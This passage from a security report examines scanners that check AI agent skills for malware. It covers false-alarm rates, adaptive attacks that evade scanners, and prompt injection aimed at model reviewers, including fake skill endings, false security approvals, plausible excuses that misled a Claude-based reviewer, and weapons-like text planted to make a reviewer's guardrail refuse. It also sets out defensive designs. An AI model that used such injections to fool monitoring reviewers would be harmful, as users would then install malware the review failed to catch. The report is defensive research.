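Higher recall doesn't fix the problem if false alarms rise with it. The scanner with the highest F1 in Guo and colleagues' test, which adds a language model to its rules, caught 98.4% of malicious skills but also flagged 23.4% of harmless ones. If 1% of skills were malicious, again about 4% of its alerts would be real, although it would miss far fewer attacks. Nearly 70% of VirusTotal's alerts would be real, but that estimate is rough because it rests on only four false alarms. VirusTotal would also miss most malicious skills if they resembled the benchmark's.

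Prevalence also changes over time. Two publishers published 88% of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and all of theirs had disappeared from ClawHub by mid-July. Without them, prevalence falls to about 0.1%, and only about 0.4% of alerts from Cisco's rules would be real. As a marketplace gets cleaner, its reviewers read more false alarms for each attack they find.

### Honest skills that look hostile

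Some harmless skills do things that are hard to tell from an attack. For example, a script in Anthropic's Office skills loads compiled code into another program. Trail of Bits found that one of Cisco's pattern rules rated the script medium severity, while the scanner's model rated it low based on the script's explanation. Neither rating seems clearly wrong. A rule strict enough to stop malware from using this technique would also block Anthropic's skills, but the script does carry some risk. It loads any existing copy of its library from a temporary folder, so an attacker who could put a file in that folder could get it to run.

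Ordinary plugins cause false alarms for more mundane reasons. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe how the small company Workloft ran SkillSpector's rules on 107 sets of files, including its own skills, four installed plugins, and 61 skills and commands from a plugin catalogue. The scan produced 276 high or critical findings, excluding thousands of repeated alerts about bundled software packages. Workloft read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven were accurate, including those about older skills that told the agent to read a password file directly. The other 269 were false positives. Some came from uninstall instructions and test files, and others from skills that quoted a well-known attack phrase to tell the agent to ignore it. SkillSpector also flagged Workloft's own security hooks because they contained the patterns they were meant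 to block.

Workloft then planted ten malicious skills and blocked any skill with a high or critical finding. This policy stopped nine of the ten, but it would also have stopped 41 of the 107 harmless sets. The malicious skill it missed was a JavaScript file that sent environment variables to a server. SkillSpector rated it medium severity because its taint rules don't cover JavaScript. SkillSpector's default threshold is less strict and would have let four of the malicious skills through.

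Many honest skills also tell the agent to download an installer and run it immediately, as the malicious skills in ClawHub's first wave did. Taneja and Weber found 705 skills with such instructions that ClawHub's scanners had all rated clean. They examined 100 by hand and found no sign of malicious intent. A single publisher was responsible for 506 of the 705, so the practice is less widespread than it appears from the total. Many companies forbid such commands regardless of who wrote them, and can enforce this with a simple rule. A marketplace that blocked every such command would reject a lot of ordinary software.

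### Attacks that adapt, and scanners that vote

In a fixed set of tests, Adversa AI's scanner missed only three attacks. The company then had AI agents write new attacks, and a separate program checked that each one still worked. The scanner detected 13 of these 191 attacks, or 6.8%. After a round of repairs, it detected 48.2%. Attackers would probably adapt to the repaired version too, so the improvement may not last.

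Adversa AI traced the misses to six causes, two of which were its own earlier attempts to reduce false alarms. One was a list of trusted destinations that also exempted places where an attacker could send stolen data. The other let a single field in the skill, which the attacker controlled, switch off five groups of detectors. Nothing an extension's author writes should be able to turn off a rule.

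Combining scanners helps a little, but only if an alert from any one of them is enough to flag a skill. Adversa AI found that this rule, applied to three scanners, caught 62.0% of adaptive attacks, compared with 50.9% for the best single scanner, but also produced the false alarms of all three. The combination with the fewest false alarms caught 1.2% of the attacks.

Requiring scanners to agree works badly because they detect different things. In Koc's ClawHub data, any two scanners agree on at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flags. VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged most of those rated suspicious. A marketplace that acted only when all three scanners flagged a skill would act on only 0.69% of skills.

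### Repairs before the rules run

Adversa AI's main recommendation is to prepare the files before matching any rules, so that the scanner checks the content the agent or computer will eventually process.

A scanner should decode text in common encodings and apply all its rules to the result. Reporting only that a file contains encoded text doesn't help much, because legitimate skills also include encoded images and fonts. Decoding needs limits on size and number of layers, as unpacking an archive does, and the scanner should record anything beyond those limits as unread.

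A scanner also has to standardise characters, because some are invisible and others look identical but have different codes. Unicode, the standard that assigns these codes, defines a normal form that merges many variants but not look-alike letters from different alphabets, so the scanner needs a separate table for those. It should search both the original and the converted text, because the conversion would garble a legitimate skill written in Russian or Greek.

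Commands can contain variables and quotation marks that change what the computer runs. The scanner should work out the final command where it can and match its rules against that. If a command depends on values that exist only at run time, the scanner should report it as unresolved.

Scanners need to parse web addresses properly. One scanner in the survey trusted any address that contained a trusted site's name, even if the address belonged to somebody else. Extracting the actual domain and comparing it with the list of trusted domains fixes this. Even then, a trusted domain isn't necessarily a safe destination, because anyone can store files on sites such as GitHub.

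The scanner also has to examine every file in the package, including hidden files and those that aren't mentioned in SKILL.md, and list whatever it couldn't analyse. A strict format that excludes compiled files and images shortens that list. Cisco's scanner already calculates an "analyzability" score for each skill.

These repairs would stop many of the disguises in Adversa AI's survey, but they would not catch a reworded instruction. They could also increase false alarms by giving the rules more text to match. Adversa AI suggests that reviewers prioritise findings that name an outside destination and check whether each address belongs to the service the skill claims to use. Reviewers can save the approved addresses and compare them with those in each update.

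### Following data from prose into code

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues described a scanner that applies taint tracking to a skill's instructions as well as its scripts. In their example, a presentation skill's instructions require the agent to run a backup script on each finished file, and the script sends the user's presentation to a stranger's server. The instruction looks routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so the danger is apparent only when the two are considered together.

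Their scanner, SCS, works in four steps.

1. A language model translates each instruction into simple program statements, using a fixed list of operations such as reading a file or sending data. Ordinary software checks the statements and returns invalid ones for correction.
2. SCS builds a graph that connects these statements with the skill's scripts, so it can follow a file from an instruction into the code.
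3. It gives each piece of data a level of trust, a level of sensitivity and a record of the operations that produced it. When SCS combines two pieces of data, the result gets the lower trust and the higher sensitivity.
4. Fixed rules look for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data in a network request. A model makes the decision only for apparent attempts to override the agent's controls, because harmless documents may quote them.

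This approach is less sensitive to wording than a pattern rule, since different phrasings of an instruction should produce the same statements. In a sample of 400 instructions, five models each translated between 92.5% and 94.5% correctly. But the translating model still reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to manipulate the model. SCS can also miss operations that aren't on its lists, and it supports scripts only in Python, JavaScript and shell. The evaluation did not include attackers who adapted to SCS.

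On 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, SCS had an average recall of 95.2% and a precision of 80.2%. Those figures imply false alarms on about 24% of the harmless skills. If 1% of skills were malicious, about 4% of SCS's alerts would be correct, the same share as for Cisco's rules. SCS would, however, catch almost three times as many malicious skills.

SCS's alerts were more reliable on ClawHub itself. It flagged 2,473 of the 66,157 skills, and the team confirmed 627 of those, a quarter, as malicious. However, 552 of the 627 came from the two largest malicious publishers. Of the other 1,921 flagged skills, the team confirmed 75 as malicious, again about 4%.

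## Prompt injection aimed at language-model reviewers and summarisers

Scanners add a model reviewer because it can interpret prose that fixed rules miss and can often work out what disguised code does. But the reviewer also reads any message the extension's author addresses to it. Malware authors were already writing such messages in early 2025, months before Anthropic announced skills.

### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from evidence

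A model reviewer's prompt usually starts with instructions from the tool's operator, such as to act as a malware analyst and answer in a fixed format. The tool then adds the extension's text, and the model processes everything as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give more weight to the operator's instructions, and the tool can mark where the extension's text begins and ends. Both measures make the model more likely to treat that text as material to review rather than as instructions, but neither guarantees it.

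In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database treats a user's text as a command. Programmers can prevent nearly all SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally dependable way to receive instructions and untrusted text separately.

The scanner skillcop, one of the eight in Adversa AI's survey, has this weakness in its simplest form. It puts the skill into the prompt after a short heading and a line of dashes, without changing any text in the skill that resembles part of the prompt. This relies on the model always recognising where the skill ends. Since skillcop's code is public, a skill's author can see exactly what the boundary looks like and imitate it.

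### How this differs from attacking the agent

Most research on hostile skills concerns the agent that later uses them. *When Skills Lie* (2026), for example, describes instructions hidden in HTML comments inside a skill. A person viewing the formatted page can't see the comments, but the agent receives them in the raw text. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) also covers concealment, and follows the company's analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, not all of which hid something.

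An attacker who hides instructions for the agent wants the reviewer to miss them, while one who targets a model reviewer wants the model to read the message and let it influence the review. A tool that passes raw text to its model can find hidden comments that a person would miss, but it also exposes the model to any message in them. The tool can't just delete comments from SKILL.md before the review, because the agent will still read them.

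A reviewer has an advantage over an agent because it never has to follow a skill's instructions. An agent must follow them to be useful, so it needs some way to tell good instructions from bad ones. An honest author also has little reason to address the reviewer.

An attacker who writes to the reviewer may want any of four results:

- **A false clean verdict.** The message tells the model what to conclude.
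- **An excuse.** The message gives a respectable reason for harmful behaviour, and the model reaches the wrong conclusion by itself.
- **No verdict.** The message makes the model, or a safety system around it, refuse to answer.
- **A misleading summary.** The message leads the model to describe the extension inaccurately, and a person or another model then relies on the description.

### Messages that ask for a clean verdict

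The earliest example in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, Cisco Talos, 2026) is FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A two-line comment told AI tools that the script was harmless and needed no analysis, and described a simple mathematical task that the script doesn't perform. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four different actors. FRUITSHELL appears to be several months older than the June 2025 sample that Red Hot Cyber's *Skynet is coming* (2025) calls the first recorded attack of this kind.

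A similar message appeared in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The package imitates the name of a popular plugin for ESLint, which checks code for mistakes, but has none of the plugin's functions. When installed, it sends the computer's environment variables to the attacker.

Koi Security traces the malicious code back to version 1.1.3. In February 2024, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation flagged version 1.1.6 as malicious, and vulnerability databases recorded the finding. npm did not remove the package, and the attacker kept publishing new versions. Version 1.2.1 contained a line of text, which the program never used, telling any model that read the code that the code was legitimate. By the time Koi Security reported this, nearly two years after the first detection, the package had almost 17,000 downloads.

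Koi Security doesn't know whether the message fooled any tool. The attacker may not have needed it, because no vulnerability database had flagged version 1.2.1; the existing entries named only the older release. The message did cause Koi Security's own scanner to flag the malicious package.

### A controlled test on two models

Adversa AI tested whether a message inside a skill could change a reviewer's verdict. It ran skillcop, a reviewer that relies entirely on a model, with two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), which is skillcop's default, and Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters). The malicious skill told the agent to download a program and run it immediately.

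| Skill | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless weather skill | Clean | Clean |
| Malicious skill | Blocked as critical | Blocked as critical |
| Malicious skill with one line asking for a clean verdict | Blocked | Clean |
| Malicious skill with a framed injection | Clean | Clean |

The framed injection surrounded its request with false context: a fake ending to the skill's text, a claim that a security team had already approved the skill, and a description of the harmful command as a placeholder.

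The first two rows are controls. The harmless skill shows that the models don't block everything. The plain malicious skill shows that both models could recognise the attack, so the later clean verdicts must come from the added text. Without that second control, a clean verdict might only mean that the model was bad at detecting malware. For example, VirusTotal's model passed a malicious file from Trail of Bits that contained no message to the reviewer, apparently because the file was very long.

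Adversa AI ran another control on Gemma, keeping the false context but removing the request for a clean verdict. Gemma blocked that version. The one-line request alone had also failed, so the attack seems to have needed both on this model.

The test used only one malicious skill and one framed injection. Adversa AI set the models to give their most likely answer every time, and a second run produced the same verdicts. That rules out a lucky result but doesn't show how many other messages would work. A stronger model might well resist this injection. However, skillcop has no fixed rules to back up the model, so nothing else in the tool can block the skill if an injection works.

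The test also measured only the reviewer's verdict. The agent that later uses the skill reads the same SKILL.md, including the claim that the harmful command is a placeholder, so it might not run the command. An attacker can avoid this by putting the message to the reviewer in a script's comments, which have no effect when the script runs and which the agent may never read.

### An excuse that the reviewer can't check

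The configuration skill from Trail of Bits set up a programmer's computer and also configured two package installers to download software from a server that an attacker could control. The server's owner could then supply altered software to everyone who used the skill. The skill contained no request for a particular verdict, but comments in its script described the server as a company's internal copy of the public registry, audited by the company's security staff, and explained why its address wasn't secret.

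Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected the change of server but wrongly rated the skill safe, with three low-severity findings. One was that publishing the skill might reveal the layout of the company's internal network. The scanner came closest to the real danger when it flagged that somebody might take over the address later, but it missed the possibility that the skill's author already owned the address, which was an ordinary public one. It also recommended moving the address into a setting so that other organisations could reuse the skill. All three scanners on skills.sh also passed the skill.

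Here the model based its reasoning on a false premise. Telling it to treat the whole skill as data might not have prevented the mistake, because the excuse is itself data, and a reviewer is supposed to take documentation into account.

The reviewer can't verify the excuse because the relevant facts are outside the package. These include whether the company exists, whether it owns the server and whether its staff audit the software there. Even if all of that is true, whether the setting is appropriate depends on who is installing the skill, because a setting that is normal for the company's employees would send a stranger's downloads through somebody else's server.

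A company that reviews skills for its own staff can answer most of these questions because it knows which servers it runs, but a public marketplace usually can't. It could look up who registered the address, but registration records often hide the owner's identity, and an attacker can choose a convincing name.

A reviewer that disregarded all explanations would make different mistakes. For example, it would probably reject Anthropic's Office skills, because their code-loading script looks like malware without its explanation.

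An excuse for suspicious code can appear outside the extension's files, and it can be as short as a name. *ALIBI* (2026), a paper about attacks on models that look for vulnerabilities in code, cites studies in which the description attached to a proposed change biased the security review, even though the code was the same. It also cites evidence that misleading comments and names make models worse at reasoning about code. So a tool that gives its reviewer a marketplace listing or a publisher's release notes gives it more text that the attacker may have written.

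### Malware that provokes a refusal

In June 2026, JFrog researchers found a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm that began with text resembling classified weapons documents. According to Cohen of JFrog, the text was meant to make a language model reviewing the file refuse on safety grounds, so that it would not report the malicious code below.

A related campaign called Hades put a similar header in Python packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* counts 37 infected files across 19 packages. Security firms interpreted the header differently. Zscaler cites StepSecurity, which read it as an instruction to classify the package as clean. The security firm Socket found both fake system instructions and material likely to trigger a safety policy, in an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). SC Media's *mini shai hulud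 hades variant affects 23 pypi package versions* reports that Socket considered a refusal the likely aim. Both readings could be right, since one header can contain an instruction to return a clean verdict and also provoke a refusal.

The refusal can come from outside the model. Cohen explains that many AI services have a guardrail, a separate safety system that checks the model's input and output and replaces its answer with a refusal if it detects a forbidden subject. JFrog gave the same Shai-Hulud file to several models through chatbots and APIs (the interfaces that other programs use), inside Claude Code, and on a local computer.

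| Model and setting | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Claude, in every setting tested | Blocked |
| Gemini through its API | Blocked |
| Gemini's chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model | Identified the malware and the planted text |

The two Gemini results suggest that a developer could try a suspicious file in a chatbot, get a good analysis, and then find that a scanner built on the same company's API refuses the file. Cohen watched some answers as they appeared and saw that, in the blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the suspicious code and the planted text when the guardrail deleted its answer.

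JFrog's comparison covers only one file and the results from June, so it does not estimate how often each service fails. Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails, so some of these services may now behave differently. An operator has to test the exact service and settings the scanner uses, and retest when either changes.

On 1 September, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reported that the security company ESET had found a similar comment in a script used against a target in Ukraine. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker. A second group of attackers has now adopted it, which suggests that they expect it to work but is weak evidence that it does.

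A model's refusal lets malware through only if the scanner fails open, meaning that it approves packages it could not check. Refusals don't affect fixed rules, and Cohen points out that the Shai-Hulud package had several suspicious features that a scanner could find without a model. For example, it ran a program during installation, although it supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe code and do nothing by themselves.

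A reviewing model's refusal is not proof of an attack. An honest skill for laboratory safety or malware analysis could contain enough alarming material to trigger the same guardrail, and its author would then need another way to get it reviewed.

### Summaries that mislead the next reader

Many tools write an explanation for a person to read as well as a verdict. VirusTotal (2026) says that its Code Insight reviewer should summarise what a skill does rather than what it claims to do, so that analysts can recognise malicious skills more easily. The summary saves time only if analysts read it instead of the whole skill, and then they can't tell what it left out.

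Cisco's report on the configuration skill described it as well structured, praised several of its security practices and wrongly identified the attacker's server as internal company infrastructure. Some of the praise was accurate, because the script did check file paths and stored no passwords. But someone deciding whether to install the skill would have learned about a possible leak of network details and nothing about the risk of altered software.

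Cisco's scanner can use a second model to remove duplicates and false positives from the combined findings. If the first model accepts an excuse from the untrusted skill, the second may receive it as part of the scanner's own findings, with nothing to show where it came from. The second model then has less evidence than the first that the excuse is unreliable.

Research on other kinds of document gives some idea of how often injected text distorts a model's output. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests injection in long texts, a small DeepSeek model summarising emails met the attacker's goal 2% of the time with no injection, 36% with a simple one, and 79% with one that falsely claimed authority. The large effect of claimed authority fits Adversa AI's result, in which the message that fooled Gemma included a false security approval.

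*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) covers models that process industrial documents for jobs such as quality control and customs classification. Of 3,000 attempted injections, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The kind of injection seemed to matter more than the job. Attempts to falsify information succeeded between 74% and 97% of the time, depending on the job, compared with 36% to 58% for attempts to override the model's instructions.

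If skills are similar, a reviewer that resists direct commands could still repeat false statements. The rates probably don't carry over, though, because a model reading a specification sheet may have nothing to compare it with, whereas a skill reviewer can often check a claim against the code. FRUITSHELL's comment described a calculation that wasn't in the script, and a careful model could detect the mismatch. The excuse in the configuration skill was harder to catch because it didn't contradict the code.

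### How often the messages in real malware work

Fetterman examined 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques steered the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. An attacker who can practise against a particular scanner would probably do better, as Trail of Bits did with its configuration skill.

Fetterman also argues that defenders can always detect these messages because they have to be in plain text. This is true in principle, since the model has to be able to read them, but whoever writes a fixed rule has to anticipate the wording, and an attacker can often get past the rule by rephrasing.

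An injected message can backfire on the attacker if it is detected. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of malicious skills, and adding a message makes it miss 35% of those it would otherwise have caught. It then misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.35 = 41.5%. Suppose also that a separate rule detects 80% of these messages and blocks the skills that contain them. If the rule's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, 0.415 × 0.20 = 8.3% of the malicious skills get through, compared with 10% without a message. With these figures, adding a message helps the attacker only if the rule detects less than about 76% of such messages.

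Blocking suspicious messages is much less favourable to the defender when the message is an excuse for what the code does. Honest skills contain many comments explaining why the code does something unusual, so a rule that blocked reassuring explanations would also block many of those comments.

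## Building a language-model review stage that tolerates hostile input

No known technique makes a language model immune to hostile text. A review stage therefore has to handle the text carefully, which helps make the model harder to fool, and also limit the damage when somebody still fools it. Those limits depend on ordinary code, which an extension's author can't influence with persuasive text.

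### Marking and cleaning the text

A random delimiter is a string that the tool generates for each scan and places before and after the extension's text. The operator's instructions tell the model that everything between the two copies is material to review. If the string has 32 random hexadecimal digits, the extension's author has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing it, so a fake ending like the one in the attack on skillcop can't match the real one. Adversa AI found random delimiters in ai-skill-scanner. But a model doesn't compare strings as strictly as a parser does, and a convincing imitation may still fool it. Delimiters also don't stop the model from believing false claims inside the text, such as the security approval in the same attack.

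Normalisation, the character clean-up that fixed rules need, also helps a model reviewer by stopping messages that the model can read but a person checking the same file can't see. It doesn't change hostile messages written in ordinary words. The tool should also escape any text that imitates the special markers in the model's chat format. ai-skill-scanner converts the text to ASCII, which has no accented letters or non-Latin scripts, so it would garble a skill written in Russian or Chinese. Keeping the original letters, removing only the invisible characters and recording each change as a finding would be safer.

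The operator's instructions can also tell the model to treat the extension as evidence. Splunk describes this approach for an AI workflow that sorts reports of security flaws. Under that approach, a report can't change the workflow, authorise an action or determine its own verdict, and the reviewer checks its claims against source code, documentation and runtime evidence. This instruction probably stops many blunt requests for a clean verdict, but it does less against the kind of false excuse that fooled Cisco's scanner, because the model can still accept the excuse as evidence.

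### Splitting long files

Splitting a very long file into overlapping pieces and reviewing each one separately avoids the truncation that defeated ClawHub's scanner. It also helps contain an injected message, since a message in one piece can't directly influence the review of another. The tool should keep the most severe result from any piece, because an average would let pages of harmless text outweigh one dangerous passage.

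Reviewing a skill in pieces produces more false alarms, however. If the model wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, a harmless skill split into 20 pieces has a 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Splitting can also separate things that are dangerous only in combination, such as an instruction to run a script and the upload code inside that script. The tool therefore needs a further step that compares the information extracted from all the pieces.

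### Extracting facts before a judgement

A model that has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict in one answer can easily overlook something. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work so that small models running on a company's own computers can do it. Fixed analysers first search the whole package for behaviour such as reading sensitive files or contacting outside servers, and record where each instance occurs. The model reads SKILL.md and lists the capabilities the skill's stated purpose requires. It then receives the evidence in context and decides whether the purpose justifies each behaviour.

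On the SkillTrustBench collection, Google's small Gemma 4 E4B model caught 64.0% of malicious skills by itself and 96.1% as part of SkillLite, while the false positive rate fell from 16.3% to 5.0%. Removing the fixed analysers cut recall to 32.6%, and removing the list of expected capabilities cut it to 29.2%. Both results are below the 64.0% the model scored alone, so the rest of SkillLite seems to work badly when one part is missing, and the drops probably exaggerate how much each component contributes.

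Fixed analysers also have a security benefit, because they don't follow instructions written in a skill, such as one to omit a network request. But SkillLite's final judge still receives the raw SKILL.md along with the evidence, so an injected message can reach it. Ou and colleagues exclude attacks on the language model from their threat model.

Fixed output fields limit what the model can pass on. The tool might accept only a severity from a list of five, a behaviour from a list of twenty, a file name and a line number. Ordinary code rejects anything else and records the review as unfinished. Cisco similarly advises that a business application expecting a customer ID should reject free-text input. Fixed fields stop the model from passing along a harmful link or command, but a fooled model can still return the permitted value "clean". Many designs also include a free-text field for the model's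 reasoning, which can carry an attacker's message to whatever reads it next.

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires its reviewing agents to quote the code or documentation behind every vulnerability they report. A script can then check that the quotation appears in the file. This catches invented findings but not vulnerabilities the model left out.

### Separating the reader from the decision

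With fixed fields, a tool can separate the model that reads hostile text from everything that has the power to act. The programmer Simon Willison proposed a version of this for AI assistants in 2023, in which one model reads untrusted text and a second can use tools but never sees that text. For an extension, the process could work like this:

1. Ordinary code extracts the text and sends it to a reader model. The reader has no tools, network access or secrets.
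2. The reader fills in a record for each action that the skill performs or requests. A record contains a type from a fixed list (such as reading a file, sending data or running a command), a file name, a line number and a target, such as a web address.
3. Code checks each record. It rejects unknown types, confirms that the target appears on the stated line, and replaces the target with a neutral label such as "address 1".
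4. Fixed rules or a second model judge the checked records. The second model sees only the types, the labels and facts that the code has looked up, such as whether address 1 is on the company's list of approved servers.
5. Code converts the judgement into one of a few permitted actions, such as holding the skill for a person to review.

Suppose the release-notes skill contains a message that takes complete control of the reader. The reader can't open a private file or contact a server, because it has no tools. It can't pass the message to the second model, because no field has room for it. If the checking code has no bugs, the worst the reader can do is fill in the records wrongly, so the host, the credentials and the marketplace's publishing system are protected.

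The summary can still be false. The reader could leave out the step that uploads the user's project files, and the shorter list of records would pass every check. Code can catch some omissions by comparing the records with the network calls that a parser finds in the scripts, but it has no equally reliable check for a request written in prose. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a 2025 system that extends Willison's idea by tracking where each piece of data came from, has the same limitation. It doesn't aim to stop an attack whose only effect is to make an assistant summarise an email incorrectly.

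Separation also removes context that would help the second model. "Send data to address 1" could describe a legitimate backup or a theft, and the explanation that might distinguish them is the kind of text the second model must not receive. A company can supply some context from its own records, but a public marketplace would probably have to send more cases to human reviewers.

SCS, the scanner that Zhao and colleagues built, comes close to this design, because its model translates instructions into simple statements and leaves most judgements to fixed rules. The model can also label a step as purely descriptive, and that step then produces no statement. An attacker who caused the model to mislabel a step this way would remove it from the analysis. Cisco's product for companies, DefenseClaw, separates only the last stage, by passing the skill scanner's verdict to a separate policy file.

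### Combining rules with a model's verdict

Since a fooled model can return a perfectly valid "clean", the tool needs a rule for cases where the model and the fixed rules disagree. Adversa AI recommends a deterministic floor: a model may add findings or downgrade minor ones, but every high or critical finding from a fixed rule has to remain. If r is the severity of the worst rule finding and m is the model's severity, the combined severity is

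- max(r, m) if r is high or critical
- m otherwise.

The release-notes skill can illustrate the three difficult cases.

When the rules report a severe finding and the model reports none, the finding keeps its severity. For example, if a taint rule finds that the script sends a password to an outside server, the finding stays critical even if the model accepts a comment that the server belongs to the user's company. The tool can attach the model's explanation for a human reviewer, marked as unverified.

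**The rules report nothing and the model reports a severe finding.** SKILL.md contains an unusually worded instruction for the agent to attach a private file to each set of notes. The wording matches none of the rules' patterns, but the model detects the request. The combined result is severe because the model is always allowed to add a finding.

**The model refuses to answer.** A refusal gives no m, so the tool can't use the formula. Any severe rule finding stands. Without one, the analysis is unfinished, and the tool must not treat the refusal as a clean verdict.

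The floor helps only if a rule has detected something severe. Cisco's rules missed about four-fifths of the MalSkillBench attacks written as instructions, and only the model could have caught those. The floor also doesn't protect medium findings, such as the one SkillSpector reported for the malicious JavaScript file in Workloft's test.

### What the floor costs in false positives

Operators often add a model to remove false alarms, but a floor prevents it from removing any finding rated severe. Nearly all the severe findings in Workloft's test were false, and a floor would keep them all.

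*SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a three-layer scanner that gives a rough upper limit on the cost. The scanner first uses fixed rules and metadata to clear most skills cheaply. A model then answers four separate questions about each remaining skill, such as whether its instructions match its description. Three other models vote on the skills that still look dangerous. Hou and Yang tested the scanner on 55 malicious and 335 harmless skills.

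| Layers used | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and metadata | 55 of 55 | 106 of 335 (31.6%) |
| Plus four questions | 55 of 55 | 28 of 335 (8.4%) |
| Plus three-model vote | 52 of 55 | 5 of 335 (1.5%) |

SkillSieve lets its models clear anything that the rules flag. If all the rules' flags had been permanent, the scanner would have caught three more malicious skills and held 101 more harmless ones. The share of harmless skills held would have risen from 1.5% to 31.6%, which is about 3,000 more skills in a marketplace with 9,900 harmless ones. A floor that made only the severe findings permanent would hold fewer harmless skills.

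The three missed skills also show the limits of voting. SkillSieve clears a skill at this stage only if all three models agree it is safe, so all three must have been wrong about each missed skill. Requiring unanimity did catch one malicious skill that a simple majority would have passed.

An operator can limit the false alarms that a floor keeps in place by choosing which rules it protects. A rule that flags many known harmless skills should be advisory until somebody improves it. A signature for known malware can keep its protection, since it seldom causes false alarms. The floor restricts only the model, so a person who has read the code can still dismiss a finding, provided the dismissal applies only to that exact version of the files.

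### How existing scanners use their models

SkillSpector's optional model compares a skill's behaviour with its stated intent, as NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* explains. According to Adversa AI, which read the code, the model's filtering does not remove high and critical rule findings. SkillSpector also treats a claim by the model that something is "verified safe" as a warning sign. Of the scanners compared here, SkillSpector most clearly sets a deterministic minimum that the model cannot override.

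Cisco's scanner can add a second model to filter the findings of the rules and the first model. Cisco's *FAQ* says that this second stage preserves true threats, but mentions no category of finding that it has to keep, so as described, it could remove any finding.

Cisco also offers a consensus mode, which runs the first model several times and keeps only the findings that most runs report. This reduces random false alarms but can help an attacker. Suppose a message makes each run miss a threat 60% of the time. If the runs were independent, at least two out of three would miss it 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 65% of the time. Keeping a finding from any of the three runs would reduce the miss rate to 0.6³ = 22% but cause more false alarms. In practice, the same model reading the same message will often make the same mistake, so neither method reliably corrects it.

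ai-skill-scanner relies mainly on a model and concentrates on protecting its input. Besides using random delimiters and normalisation, it flags apparent attempts to manipulate the reviewer. It applies the normalisation only to the model's copy of the text, so its fixed rules don't benefit.

SkillProbe uses a stricter combination rule than a floor. Its first stage runs several checks, some using fixed rules and some using models, and a "block" result from any of them blocks the skill. Later stages compare the skill's documented behaviour with what its code does, and look for dangerous combinations of skills. Guo, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the software coordinating the agents itself becomes a target.

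SkillProbe's verdicts depend heavily on the language model it uses. On the 20 most popular ClawHub skills, the share it approved only conditionally ranged from 5% to 45% across eight models. In a run on 2,500 skills with one model, the share was 30.4%. Nobody had established which of those skills were harmful, so these results can't show how accurate SkillProbe is.

Ou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the other designs. They used MalSkillBench and two other collections: SkillTrustBench, with 2,863 malicious and 1,643 harmless skills, and MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, with 157 malicious skills found in public registries and 299 harmless ones. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate.

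| Scanner | MalSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | MaliciousAgentSkillsBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco, rules only | 25.7% / 12.0% | 71.3% / 13.8% | 7.2% / 4.4% |
| Cisco, with a model | 90.7% / 46.0% | 95.0% / 43.6% | 81.5% / 26.4% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 47.8% / 20.7% | 86.7% / 27.9% | 15.9% / 13.7% |
| SkillSpector, with a model | 63.8% / 27.2% | 91.5% / 41.5% | 20.9% / 20.7% |
| SkillLite | 86.9% / 5.1% | 96.1% / 5.0% | 73.7% / 4.8% |

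Adding a model increased both recall and false alarms in all six comparisons. If 1% of skills were malicious, then at the MalSkillBench rates about 2% of alerts from Cisco's scanner with a model would be real, compared with 15% for SkillLite. Both percentages are low, but SkillLite would give reviewers about an eighth as many alerts to read.

These results may be unfair to the commercial scanners. Ou and colleagues built SkillLite for small models and ran Cisco's scanner with the same small model. SkillSpector kept timing out with that model, so they ran it with GPT-4.1-nano instead. A stronger model might produce far fewer false alarms. SkillLite also missed 26% of the malicious skills from public registries, twice its miss rate on MalSkillBench.

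SkillSieve's 94.5% recall is uncertain because it was measured on only 55 malicious skills. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 98%. Hou and Yang also set the first layer's threshold just below the lowest score of any malicious skill in the same benchmark. This guaranteed that the first layer would miss none of them, so that result is weak evidence of how well it would catch new attacks.

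### Defences against an attacker who adapts

All the accuracy figures above come from fixed collections, where no attacker could revise a skill after seeing the verdict. Few tests target the model stage itself.

| System | Main protection for the model stage | Test by an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Optional repeated runs | Trail of Bits revised a skill by hand until it passed |
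| SkillSpector | Severe rule findings remain | None reported; Adversa AI read the code |
| ai-skill-scanner | Delimiters and normalisation | None reported; Adversa AI read the code |
| SkillLite | Evidence from fixed analysers | None; attacks on the model are out of scope |
| SkillProbe | Any check can block | None reported |
| SkillSieve | Unanimous vote needed to clear | 100 fixed samples, none aimed at the models |

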